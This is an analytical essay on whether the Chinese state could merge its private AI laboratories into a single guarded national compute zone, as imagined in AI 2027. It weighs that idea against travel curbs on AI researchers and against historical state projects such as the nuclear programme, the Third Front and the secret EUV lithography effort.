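China's authorities intervened in the sale of Manus, an AI start-up, even though it had moved from China to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion, and in April 2026 China's planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*. The authorities also barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation. On 15 September new rules allowed exit bans for people who endanger the country's industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express reported in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

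The government has since told some founders and executives that their spouses and children also need approval, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* adds that officials plan to expand the list over time.

This list might be the government's most useful tool for moving researchers to a single site, since it would already know whom to move. But keeping someone in China is much easier than making them live and work in a guarded compound. A researcher who can't leave the country can still go home in the evening, change employers or start a company. Bloomberg also warned that the rules might push ambitious engineers to leave China before they become important enough to need permission.

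### Where the researchers are

According to Bloomberg, most of China's top AI specialists work for large technology companies or private start-ups. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance are in Beijing, and Tencent is in Shenzhen. A zone at Tianwan would therefore need researchers from several cities, but the total number might not be very large. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, found about 200 authors on five DeepSeek papers. China could easily house several times that many researchers and their families.

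More than half of those authors had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. DeepSeek's staff are therefore easier to clear for secret work than one might expect from Irene Zhang's remarks on China's star researchers, but the security services would still have to examine dozens of people with American contacts.

Many other Chinese researchers work abroad, where the government cannot reassign them. The research group MacroPolo studied the top authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. About 47% of them had earned their first degree in China, but only about 28% of all the top authors worked at institutions there. So at least two in five of those educated in China worked elsewhere. These shares may have changed since then. A national project would presumably want some of these researchers to return, and guarded housing and restrictions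 on their families would not attract them.

### Mergers the state has ordered, and others it has stopped

Beijing can merge technology companies quickly when it owns them. In May 2008 it announced a reorganization of its telecom operators, and by early 2009 six of them had become three. China Unicom absorbed China Netcom and sold one of its mobile networks to China Telecom. That is about as fast as the merger of the laboratories in AI 2027. But the government already appointed the heads of the telecom companies, so it did not have to persuade a founder to work under a competitor. The companies' engineers were also running networks that stayed where they were.

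There seems to be no public case of the Chinese government forcing two private AI laboratories to merge. Beijing is better known for preventing mergers between private companies. In July 2021 the market regulator blocked Tencent's plan to combine Huya and DouYu, two video-game streaming sites, because it would have given Tencent too much market power. The Manus order separated a company from its foreign buyer.

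The number of laboratories is growing. In October 2026, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* described three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that had begun to build their own language models, and compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. Officials preparing a merger would have had a reason to discourage these newcomers, which compete with existing laboratories for chips and engineers.

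### The state's own institutes

The state also has its own research institutes, which could form the core of a national project without any takeover. One is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, which works with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Johnson describes its task as building agents with the basic mental abilities of a person. But the institute has mostly worked on approaches other than the large language models that companies develop, and it hasn't produced a model that competes with theirs.

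Shanghai AI Laboratory, also founded in 2020, has published a series of large language models called InternLM and has taken part in experiments on training across several cities. Its models are useful to researchers, but the Chinese models that worry American companies come from other developers. According to the Reuters report on the Commerce Ministry's meetings, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comes close to leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

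Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is the most visible example of a state institute cooperating with companies. In 2021 it worked with Huawei on PanGu-α, a model with up to 200 billion parameters, which they trained on 2,048 Ascend chips. In the same year it developed a 260-billion-parameter model with Baidu. Both were large for their time. Companies have therefore shared methods with a state institute and used its chips, but in joint projects that each company could leave.

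There is much less evidence that today's leading laboratories share unpublished methods, private data or chips with the institutes. The laboratories also publish a great deal, which helps the institutes and everyone else.

People have often moved from public research to private companies. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tang Jie, who led that project, also co-founded Z.ai. According to Johnson, the investment firm Shanda recruited Dai Jifeng, an associate professor at Tsinghua, in 2025 to build an AGI company that would compete with DeepSeek. To lead the national effort, a state institute would have to reverse this movement.

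### What a merger would cost

Several competing laboratories will usually test more ideas than one laboratory with a single plan. Few planners would have picked DeepSeek when it was a hedge fund's side project. According to DeepSeek's own figures, reported by Tech Times, its V4 model needs 27% of its predecessor's computing per token when handling a million-token text. A merged laboratory might also have found a way to do this, but a rival with plenty of chips would have had less reason to look for one.

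Researchers might also leave. Liang opened DeepSeek's first funding round partly because competitors were hiring his staff and he wanted to offer employees shares. Luo Fuli had already left to lead the team behind Xiaomi's MiMo models. A merger would end most of this poaching, since few rivals would be left to join. But researchers who couldn't leave might work less hard, because a merger would also remove the chance to get rich from a start-up, which is one reason talented people at these companies work such long hours.

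Political supervision can slow research. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but that persistent technical problems forced it to return to Nvidia chips for training and delay the release. DeepSeek lost months because officials wanted to support Chinese chips, though the pressure may have helped later, since V4 runs on Huawei chips. In a national laboratory, officials could make such decisions regularly, and no competitor would be free to ignore them and show that they were wrong.

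The founders are another difficulty. According to The Decoder, Liang told investors that he puts basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit, which might make him the best candidate to run DeepCent. But he also wants to keep releasing open models, and a secret national project could not allow that. Founders of the other companies would have to take orders from him, or he from one of them. Beijing can appoint a leader, but the founders passed over may then put little effort into the project.

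The Cairo Review calls the risk a paradox of control. The Chinese government can force a laboratory to cooperate more easily than Washington can, but a laboratory that loses its best people and answers to bureaucrats may fall behind even with plenty of chips. It also notes that official plans contain many measures to attract talent, raise pay and support private firms, which suggests that policymakers are aware of the risk.

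### What pooled chips could gain

All of these drawbacks might be acceptable if chips are what laboratories lack most. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". DeepSeek, his company, has raised about $23 billion in two rounds, which would pay for roughly a sixth of the zone of February 2027 at the costs Epoch AI estimates for Chinese sites with Huawei chips. If DeepSeek can't afford to train the largest models, smaller laboratories can't either.

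Kokotajlo's rule of thumb (three times the speed for ten times the compute) also gives a rough idea of how much damage a merger could do before it stopped being worthwhile. That limit depends largely on how much of the combined compute the leading laboratory already has, because it would gain much less from the merger if it had half than if it had a sixth.

| Leading laboratory's share of the pooled compute before the merger | Speed of research afterwards, if nothing else changed | Loss of efficiency that would cancel the gain | Time needed to make up for a six-month standstill |
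|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.4 times as fast | 28% | 21 months |
| A quarter | 1.9 times as fast | 48% | 12 months |
| A sixth | 2.4 times as fast | 57% | 10 months |

The last column counts from the start of the standstill. A merger of six equal laboratories could therefore go quite badly and still leave China, a year after the standstill began, ahead of where it would have been without the merger. If one company already had half the chips, recovering from the same disruption would take China nearly two years, which is most of the race in AI 2027.

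The rule is only a guess, and it doesn't count the ideas that separate laboratories would have found and published. A bigger problem is that the argument supports pooling chips but not people. The government could give one laboratory the use of its rivals' clusters and leave every researcher where they are. That laboratory would get nearly all of the gain in the table, without a dispute over who runs the merged company or a move to the coast. The other laboratories would still suffer, and some of their staff would probably ask to join the chosen one.

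### Direction, a favoured company or a merger

People often use "nationalization" for three different outcomes. The government can direct laboratories that stay independent, favour one over the rest, or merge them and house their staff on site. AI 2027 depicts all three happening over about a year and a half.

| Outcome | What it requires | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of independent laboratories | Permits, reviews, travel approval and informal pressure | Strong, and growing during 2026 |
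| One favoured company | First claim on new chips, and rivals who give up some of theirs | Weak, though DeepSeek has attracted a lot of state money |
| Full merger with staff on site | One leader, shared secrets, relocation | No public sign |

The Chinese state can clearly direct AI companies. Officials influence what these companies may release, which chips they may buy and where their best people may travel, and they tightened several of these controls within a few months.

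The evidence doesn't yet show the state favouring one company. DeepSeek has the most impressive list of investors, but it was to get its H200 permits alongside Alibaba and ByteDance, and it gave its state-linked investors hardly any votes. ChinaTalk's four contributors were imagining something close to a single favoured company when they put the chance of a state lock-down at between 10 and 45%. This could happen without any announcement, for example if Huawei's best chips began going to DeepSeek first.

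To fully merge the laboratories, the government would have to do several things it hasn't done with private AI companies. However, it has kept scientists in secret projects before, and reportedly does so now in its programme to build chipmaking lithography machines.

The Cairo Review names five developments that could make Beijing consider harder measures:

- an indispensable laboratory that resists the state's guidance;
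- a serious accident or political incident involving a model;
- a war or acute crisis, for instance over Taiwan;
- a dangerous American breakthrough while China depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's;
- loss of control over compute, for example because laboratories rely on clusters abroad.

Two of these already describe 2026 fairly well. Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Chinese officials, and Chinese laboratories were training their best models largely on Nvidia chips in other countries. Beijing responded with travel rules, permits to buy more American chips and meetings about exports. The Cairo Review expects that even in a worse crisis, Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and control over who gets compute. Control over compute would give Beijing the most important part of the zone in AI 2027, while the laboratories kept their names,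 founders and offices in Hangzhou and Beijing.

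## What earlier state projects show

The Chinese government has no record of merging rival private AI laboratories, but it has previously taken people, factories and money from many organizations for a single goal. In the 1950s and 1960s, leading physicists disappeared from public life to work on its nuclear weapons programme at guarded sites in the far west. DeepCent's researchers do something similar in AI 2027.

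People who think the state could build such a zone tend to cite China's atomic bomb program because it succeeded. Failed projects get less attention, so anyone comparing projects has to look for them. The bomb program and today's secret effort to build advanced chipmaking machines resemble the zone most closely. The Third Front of the 1960s and the new city of Xiong'an show how well the state can move people. The Three Gorges Dam shows how it builds one enormous site, and the national chip funds show how much funding can achieve. The list includes HSMC, a chip factory in Wuhan, because it failed. Cases picked this way can show how such projects work, but not how often they succeed.

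### How the whole-nation system works

In China the term "whole-nation system" also describes the Olympic programme, and *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) uses the comparison to explain industrial policy. Athletes come up through local competitions and several rounds of national selection, and the state leaves daily organization to partners it trusts. In industry, exports take the place of medals, so a firm that sells well abroad looks more deserving of support. Firms, like athletes, face a lot of competition before any are selected, and on this reading DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba may still be at that stage.

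The Party revived the idea in 2019 and included it in the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. Under Mao the state owned nearly everything it wanted to mobilize, but the new version has to enlist private companies through incentives, rules and political pressure. *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes about two dozen national "innovation consortia" that do this, including one for computing networks. A central state company leads each consortium, and its members are universities, institutes and private firms. Above the consortia, Xi and the Central Committee choose the goals, and Party commissions make ministries and regions comply, according to Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*.

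The name suggests that China concentrates its resources on a few things. Groenewegen-Lau looked for evidence of this and found none. Other scholars had counted about 50 priority technologies, which he considers far too many, and data on research funding, investment and patents showed no clear favourites. But he was writing in early 2024 and relied on public information, so he would have missed secret priorities, and China had at least one at the time, the lithography programme.

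### Two Bombs, One Satellite

"Two Bombs, One Satellite" is the Chinese name for the programmes that produced nuclear weapons, the missiles to carry them, and a satellite. The nuclear programme officially began on 15 January 1955. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a model bomb and technical data, but in June 1959 it told Beijing it would not deliver them (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). China continued alone and tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. It launched its first satellite in April 1970.

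China did not build its nuclear programme entirely alone. The last Soviet nuclear advisers left in August 1960, and Shen and Xia conclude in *Between Aid and Restriction* that Soviet help had by then given China a comprehensive nuclear industry. Losing that help was a serious setback, but it came too late to stop the programme.

In 1962 the Party created a Central Special Commission to oversee all these projects. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, so it could settle disputes that ministries would otherwise have dragged out. He also let very few people know the most sensitive details. According to ThePrint, only eight people were to know when the first bomb test would happen. In code, they called the bomb "Miss Qiu" and the test tower her dressing table.

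Party leaders took what the programme needed from the rest of the country. In July 1961, during a famine, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961) called for students, scientists, health officials and industrial workers to join the effort, and for factories, equipment, medicine and hospitals to serve it exclusively. The Committee addressed the order to the military, the planning and economic commissions and the Party groups inside the ministries concerned. An official Chinese history, translated in JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), dates faster work on uranium enrichment and bomb design from this decision.

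The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimate that China's nuclear weapons programme cost about 10.7 billion yuan up to the first test, roughly two years of the country's defence budget at the time.

Many scientists moved to work on the bomb. Wang Ganchang, one of China's best physicists, worked under a false name for 17 years. Deng Jiaxian, who led the bomb's design, could not tell his wife what he was doing. Their best-known workplace was Factory 221, on the high grassland of Qinghai province, which is the nearest historical equivalent of the compound at Tianwan. But Factory 221 handled only the last stage of production. More than 20 national departments and 900 factories helped produce the enriched uranium alone, according to The World of Chinese's *Factory 221* (2015). The main enrichment plant was in Lanzhou, a reactor complex was in the Gansu desert, and the test site was in Xinjiang.

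Mao's support protected China's nuclear programme, but The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that it succeeded partly because the Central Committee and the army shielded it from his interventions. The rest of the economy had no such protection. In the Great Leap Forward, which Mao launched in 1958, local officials competed to report impossible harvests. The Daily Economy's *China’s AI Hype Echoes Mao’s ‘Satellite’ Era*, an opinion piece, says people called this "launching a satellite". Mao believed the figures, and China exported grain while tens of millions starved.

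The Great Leap was also a national mobilization under a determined leader, and it happened in the same years as the bomb programme. One difference is that officials could inflate harvest reports but could not fake a nuclear explosion. Compute would be harder to fake than a harvest but easier than an explosion. An official with a quota of EFLOPS to deliver to a national project could meet it with old chips that no laboratory wants, but DeepCent's engineers would notice as soon as they tried to train a model on them.

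### The Third Front

In 1964 Mao feared an attack by the United States, which was escalating the war in Vietnam, and increasingly one by the Soviet Union. Much of China's industry was on the coast or in the north-east, within easy reach of bombers, so he ordered a second industrial base, called the Third Front, in the mountains of the interior. Between 1965 and 1980 the state spent nearly 40% of its construction budget on it, about 205 billion yuan.

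Planners built new factories and also moved existing ones. From 1964 to 1971 they sent about 380 plants or parts of plants inland, with some 145,000 workers and 38,000 machines. Coastal factories often had to split in two and give the inland half good equipment and experienced staff. A cloud company that had to send half its best chips to Tianwan would be in much the same position.

This is the strongest evidence that the Chinese state can move skilled people against their employers' wishes. But moving those 145,000 workers took seven years, and at the time the state controlled grain rations, urban housing and nearly every job. A worker who refused risked losing all three. Unless the police get involved, an AI researcher who turns down a move to Tianwan can live on savings or find another job.

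The Third Front's results were poor for the money. The large steelworks at Panzhihua, in Sichuan, produced its first iron in 1970, about five years after construction began, and still operates. But many other plants stood in narrow valleys far from suppliers and customers, and from 1983 the government closed, merged or moved a large number of them. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that China's industrial output was 10 to 15% lower than it would have been without the Third Front. The attack never came, so nobody knows how well the hidden factories would have survived one.

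In the Third Front campaign, Mao's planners responded to the threat of attack by spreading factories out, under a slogan that told builders to stay close to the mountains, disperse and hide. In AI 2027, China's leadership also fears attack, but it gathers its chips at one coastal site, Tianwan. This makes some sense as protection against spies, because a single site is easier to fence and guard. But fences and guards help less against bombs, so a government that remembered the Third Front would have an obvious reason to object to putting so many chips in one place on the coast.

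### The secret lithography programme

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip.

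The working conditions resemble those of the zone more closely than anything else known in China today. One engineer who had worked for ASML received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases. At Huawei, which coordinates much of the programme, staff on the chip teams often sleep at their workplace and are not allowed to go home during the week. Those with the most sensitive tasks have limited phone access. About 100 recent graduates take old ASML machines apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk.

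The central government runs the programme. According to Chinese state media, Ding Xuexiang is in charge of the wider semiconductor strategy. Huawei connects companies and state institutes across the country, with thousands of engineers among them, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders. Huawei's role resembles DeepCent's in that both are private companies organizing a national effort involving other firms and institutes.

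However, the programme is easier to run than the zone would be. The optics came from an institute in Changchun, about 2,600 km from the secret laboratory in Shenzhen, so engineers outside the laboratory do much of the work. The teams at Huawei are also cut off from one another's work. DeepCent protects its secrets with a wall around everyone, and the researchers inside pool their ideas, data and chips. That may be better for research, but one spy inside could learn far more than a spy on a single lithography team.

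The state also used money to attract many of these people. Its recruitment drive for chip experts abroad offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home, and the Changchun institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for researchers with doctorates. The state would not have had to pay so much if it could order the right people to work in a compound. But many of the recruits were retired or worked for a foreign company, so Beijing had less power over them than it has over DeepSeek's staff.

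By the time of the report, the programme was about six years old. Its official goal was to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to it considered 2030 more realistic. Even 2030 would be quick compared with ASML, which had a working prototype in 2001 but didn't see the technology produce commercial chips until 2019.

In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV machine but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed a prototype light source. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous operation. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with some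 of the earliest Western sources, from 2007 to 2012, though the company seems to measure its output at a point in the machine where the reading is higher. Commercial systems need about 500 watts, according to the Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*.

South Korean specialists suspect that such announcements are partly political. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University says that Beijing may want to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University thinks state-backed projects need to show results and attract more funding. Experts are much more pessimistic than the project's insiders, and doubt that China will have a commercially viable machine within ten years. The two groups may mean different things, since a few working chips from a prototype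 would meet the 2028 target but would not be enough for a chip factory.

Progress is slow even with the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei as a central organizer here too, backing suppliers and introducing them to chipmakers such as SMIC. The most important Chinese machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report covered in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. With secrecy, money and the leadership's attention, China has so far built a prototype but achieved hardly any of the production volume needed to end its shortage of AI chips.

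### A dam, a city and chip factories

The Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze is the best example of a single giant site. Parliament approved it in April 1992, though about a third of the delegates voted against it, abstained or did not vote, which almost never happens there. A State Council committee under the premier took charge, and a new state company built it. The dam first produced power in 2003 and had all its main turbines by 2012. It cost about 200 billion yuan, and some 1.3 million people had to leave their homes.

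The government raised part of the money through a small charge on electricity bills across most of the country. This spread the cost so thinly that no company or province had much reason to resist. The burden of a zone that took 80% of new chips would fall on a handful of cloud companies, and the effect would be immediate.

High-speed rail was a similar national effort spread across many sites. The Ministry of Railways was the only big customer for fast trains, so from 2004 it could make foreign manufacturers compete to share their technology. The first 350 km/h line opened in 2008. Provinces contributed land and money because they wanted stations. The planners of the national computing network can offer local governments a comparable benefit, but a zone at Tianwan would offer nothing to anyone outside Jiangsu.

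Xiong'an is a better test of whether important organizations will move when the leader wants them to. In April 2017 the government announced a new city about 100 km south of Beijing that would take in universities, hospitals and company headquarters from the crowded capital. Xi has promoted it personally. By early 2024 investment had passed 670 billion yuan, and builders had put up about 4,000 buildings.

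People moved to Xiong'an much more slowly than buildings went up. The first big state companies began moving their headquarters staff only in the mid-2020s, although the government appoints their bosses. Employees had homes in Beijing, spouses with jobs there and children at some of the country's best schools, so Beijing built branches of its own schools and a hospital in Xiong'an to attract them. Xi has described Xiong'an as a project for a thousand years, so he may not have wanted to force the pace. Still, moving private researchers to an industrial stretch of coast within months would be a very different undertaking.

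The national chip funds show what money can do without relocation. The three funds, set up in 2014, 2019 and 2024, raised nearly 690 billion yuan in total, about 139 billion of it in the first. Much of the money came from the finance ministry, state banks and state companies, including the tobacco monopoly. The funds bought stakes in many firms, including SMIC. In 2022 investigators opened corruption cases against several fund managers. China now has a much stronger chip industry than in 2014, but it still can't make enough good AI chips.

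HSMC, a local project from the same boom, never produced a chip. A little-known private company and a district government in Wuhan founded it in November 2017 and planned to invest 128 billion yuan. They hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker. In December 2019 they held a ceremony for the arrival of an ASML machine, and soon afterwards pledged it to a bank for a loan. The private partner never supplied the money it had promised. The local government took over in late 2020 and dismissed the staff a few months later.

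Central control would probably have prevented this failure, because experts at a national agency could have checked the investors and the technology. The district officials were eager to have an advanced chip factory and knew little about chips. But a national project can also go wrong when nobody dares to question it, and then there are no better results from another district to reveal the mistake.

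### The cases side by side

| Project | Who was in command | Resources and cost | Staff | Sites | Time and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Bombs, One Satellite | Central Special Commission under Zhou Enlai | Ministries, factories, universities; about 10.7 billion yuan for the first bomb | Moved to remote sites | Many | Bomb after almost 10 years |
| Third Front | Mao and central planners | Coastal factories and nearly 40% of state construction spending | Moved with their factories | Many | Major plants after 5 years or more; many later closed or moved |
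| EUV machines | Central government, with Huawei coordinating | Companies, institutes, recruits from abroad; cost unknown | Some live on site during the week | Many | Prototype after about 6 years, no known chips |
| Three Gorges Dam | State Council committee and a state company | Charge on electricity, loans; about 200 billion yuan | Workers came for the construction | One | First power after 11 years |
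| Xiong'an | Xi and central planners | State budgets and companies; over 670 billion yuan by early 2024 | Slow moves from Beijing | One | Unfinished after 9 years |
| National chip funds | Finance ministry and other state investors | State banks and companies; nearly 690 billion yuan | Stayed where they were | Many | Stronger industry after 12 years, chips still scarce |
| HSMC | District government and a private partner | Local money and credit; 128 billion yuan planned | Hired from Taiwan and elsewhere | One | Collapsed after about 3 years |

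The three projects most closely tied to national security each used many sites. The single-site projects were a dam, a city and a factory, each of which has to be in one place. A single compute zone is still possible, since chips training the same model benefit from being close together, unlike uranium mines. But the history doesn't support the idea that Beijing tends to build one big compound when it is worried about its enemies.

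The successful projects all took at least several years. The bomb took more than three years even counting from the decision of July 1961, when the industry already existed and the whole Party apparatus had orders to help. In AI 2027, the zone reaches 2 million H100-equivalents about eight months after its founding.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The timing comparison is partly unfair. Chinese physicists had to work out how to build a bomb, and the Shenzhen engineers have to learn how to make mirrors that almost nobody can make. The zone's builders would mainly have to put up halls and fill them with chips that factories already produce, and China can do that kind of work very quickly. In early 2020, workers in Wuhan built the 1,000-bed Huoshenshan hospital in about ten days. A datacentre takes far longer because of its power supply and cooling, but it needs no scientific breakthrough.

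Ownership is a greater difficulty. The bomb programme had no private producers and only one customer, the state. When Zhou Enlai's commission took over a factory, the managers lost no profits, because the state already owned the factory and its output. AI chips already earn money for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which would lose that income if the state took the chips. The lithography programme also avoids this conflict, since no Chinese company has an EUV business to lose. Huawei has a commercial reason to take part, because American sanctions keep it from getting its best chips made abroad.

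The state has found it easier to create something China lacked than to take away something several companies were already using. The main exception is the Third Front, which took place when the government owned both the old factories and the new ones.

How much a project must produce also matters. A few nuclear bombs changed how other countries treated China. Cheung notes that Mao's strategic programmes innovated in the laboratory but produced few weapons. A small number of excellent chips is of little use for AI, because the zone needs hundreds of thousands at first and soon millions. The lithography programme and the chip funds have fallen short in this kind of mass production.

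Both the bomb engineers and the lithography engineers knew their goal was possible because somebody else had already reached it. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that this is an advantage for China. But nobody has built the superhuman AI that the zone is for. This is less of a problem in AI 2027, where China is a follower that can copy much of what it needs from OpenBrain. If Chinese laboratories had to work out the methods themselves, a planner would have more reason to keep several of them.

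Groenewegen-Lau similarly finds that Chinese industry is very good at scaling up proven technologies, many of which have some foreign inspiration, and has most trouble turning its own inventions into products. The state's strengths would therefore help a zone more in copying OpenBrain than in overtaking it, which would depend more on the kind of work that the whole-nation system does badly.

### What has changed in the state's favour

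China is far richer than it was in 1964. Lewis and Xue's estimate of the bomb's cost equals about a tenth of China's economic output in 1957, though the state spread the spending over ten years. At the prices paid for recent Chinese sites with Huawei chips, the February 2027 zone would cost roughly 1 trillion yuan, less than 1% of China's annual output today. The August 2027 zone, two and a half times as large, would cost less than 2%. If the government decided the zone was a matter of survival, it could afford it, provided there were enough chips to buy.

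China also builds far more than it used to. The Three Gorges Dam, with a capacity of 22.5 GW, was the largest power project in the world. In 2024 alone, China added about 277 GW of solar capacity, more than twelve times the dam's, though solar panels produce much less electricity than a dam of the same capacity. The zone's 2 GW would be a small addition by comparison. Steel and cement, which planners had to ration in the 1960s, are now often in surplus.

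The leadership has also restored a strong central body for science. The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023 and headed by Ding Xuexiang, replaced four weaker groups. Cheung sees it as a return to something like the 1962 commission, but with a far larger and more commercial system to manage. The new commission chooses national research tasks and decides how to use the national laboratories. It had met three times by the beginning of 2024, and by the middle of that year more than ten provinces had set up their own commissions, many led by the provincial Party secretary and governor. If Xi ordered a national AI project, he would already have an organization to run it.

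The commission may be less powerful than it looks. The science ministry acts as its secretariat, and before the reform the ministry had only 364 staff positions of its own, with several hundred more people in affiliated bodies. Cheung also describes a system in which scores of ministries and agencies compete. But he is more impressed by the new arrangements than Groenewegen-Lau, who calls the state's efforts to connect research with industry piecemeal and slow. Cheung focuses on the chain of command, while Groenewegen-Lau focuses on funding and results.

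Ding oversees the semiconductor strategy that includes the secret laboratory in Shenzhen, so he knows how to run a closed project. But for computing he has called for a national network of existing centres and a market-oriented approach. This suggests that the leadership doesn't think computing needs the same treatment as semiconductors, though Ding could change his mind.

A foreign shock has changed Chinese priorities before. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States called it a mistake, but Chinese leaders concluded that their country was in grave danger. According to Cheung, they started the 995 programme, a set of urgent weapons projects supervised directly by the top leadership, including anti-ship ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters. The General Secretary in AI 2027 has a similar change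 of mind, and the 995 programme shows that China's real leaders can respond to a threat by immediately starting a large secret effort. China's first stealth fighter did not fly until January 2011, almost twelve years after the bombing.
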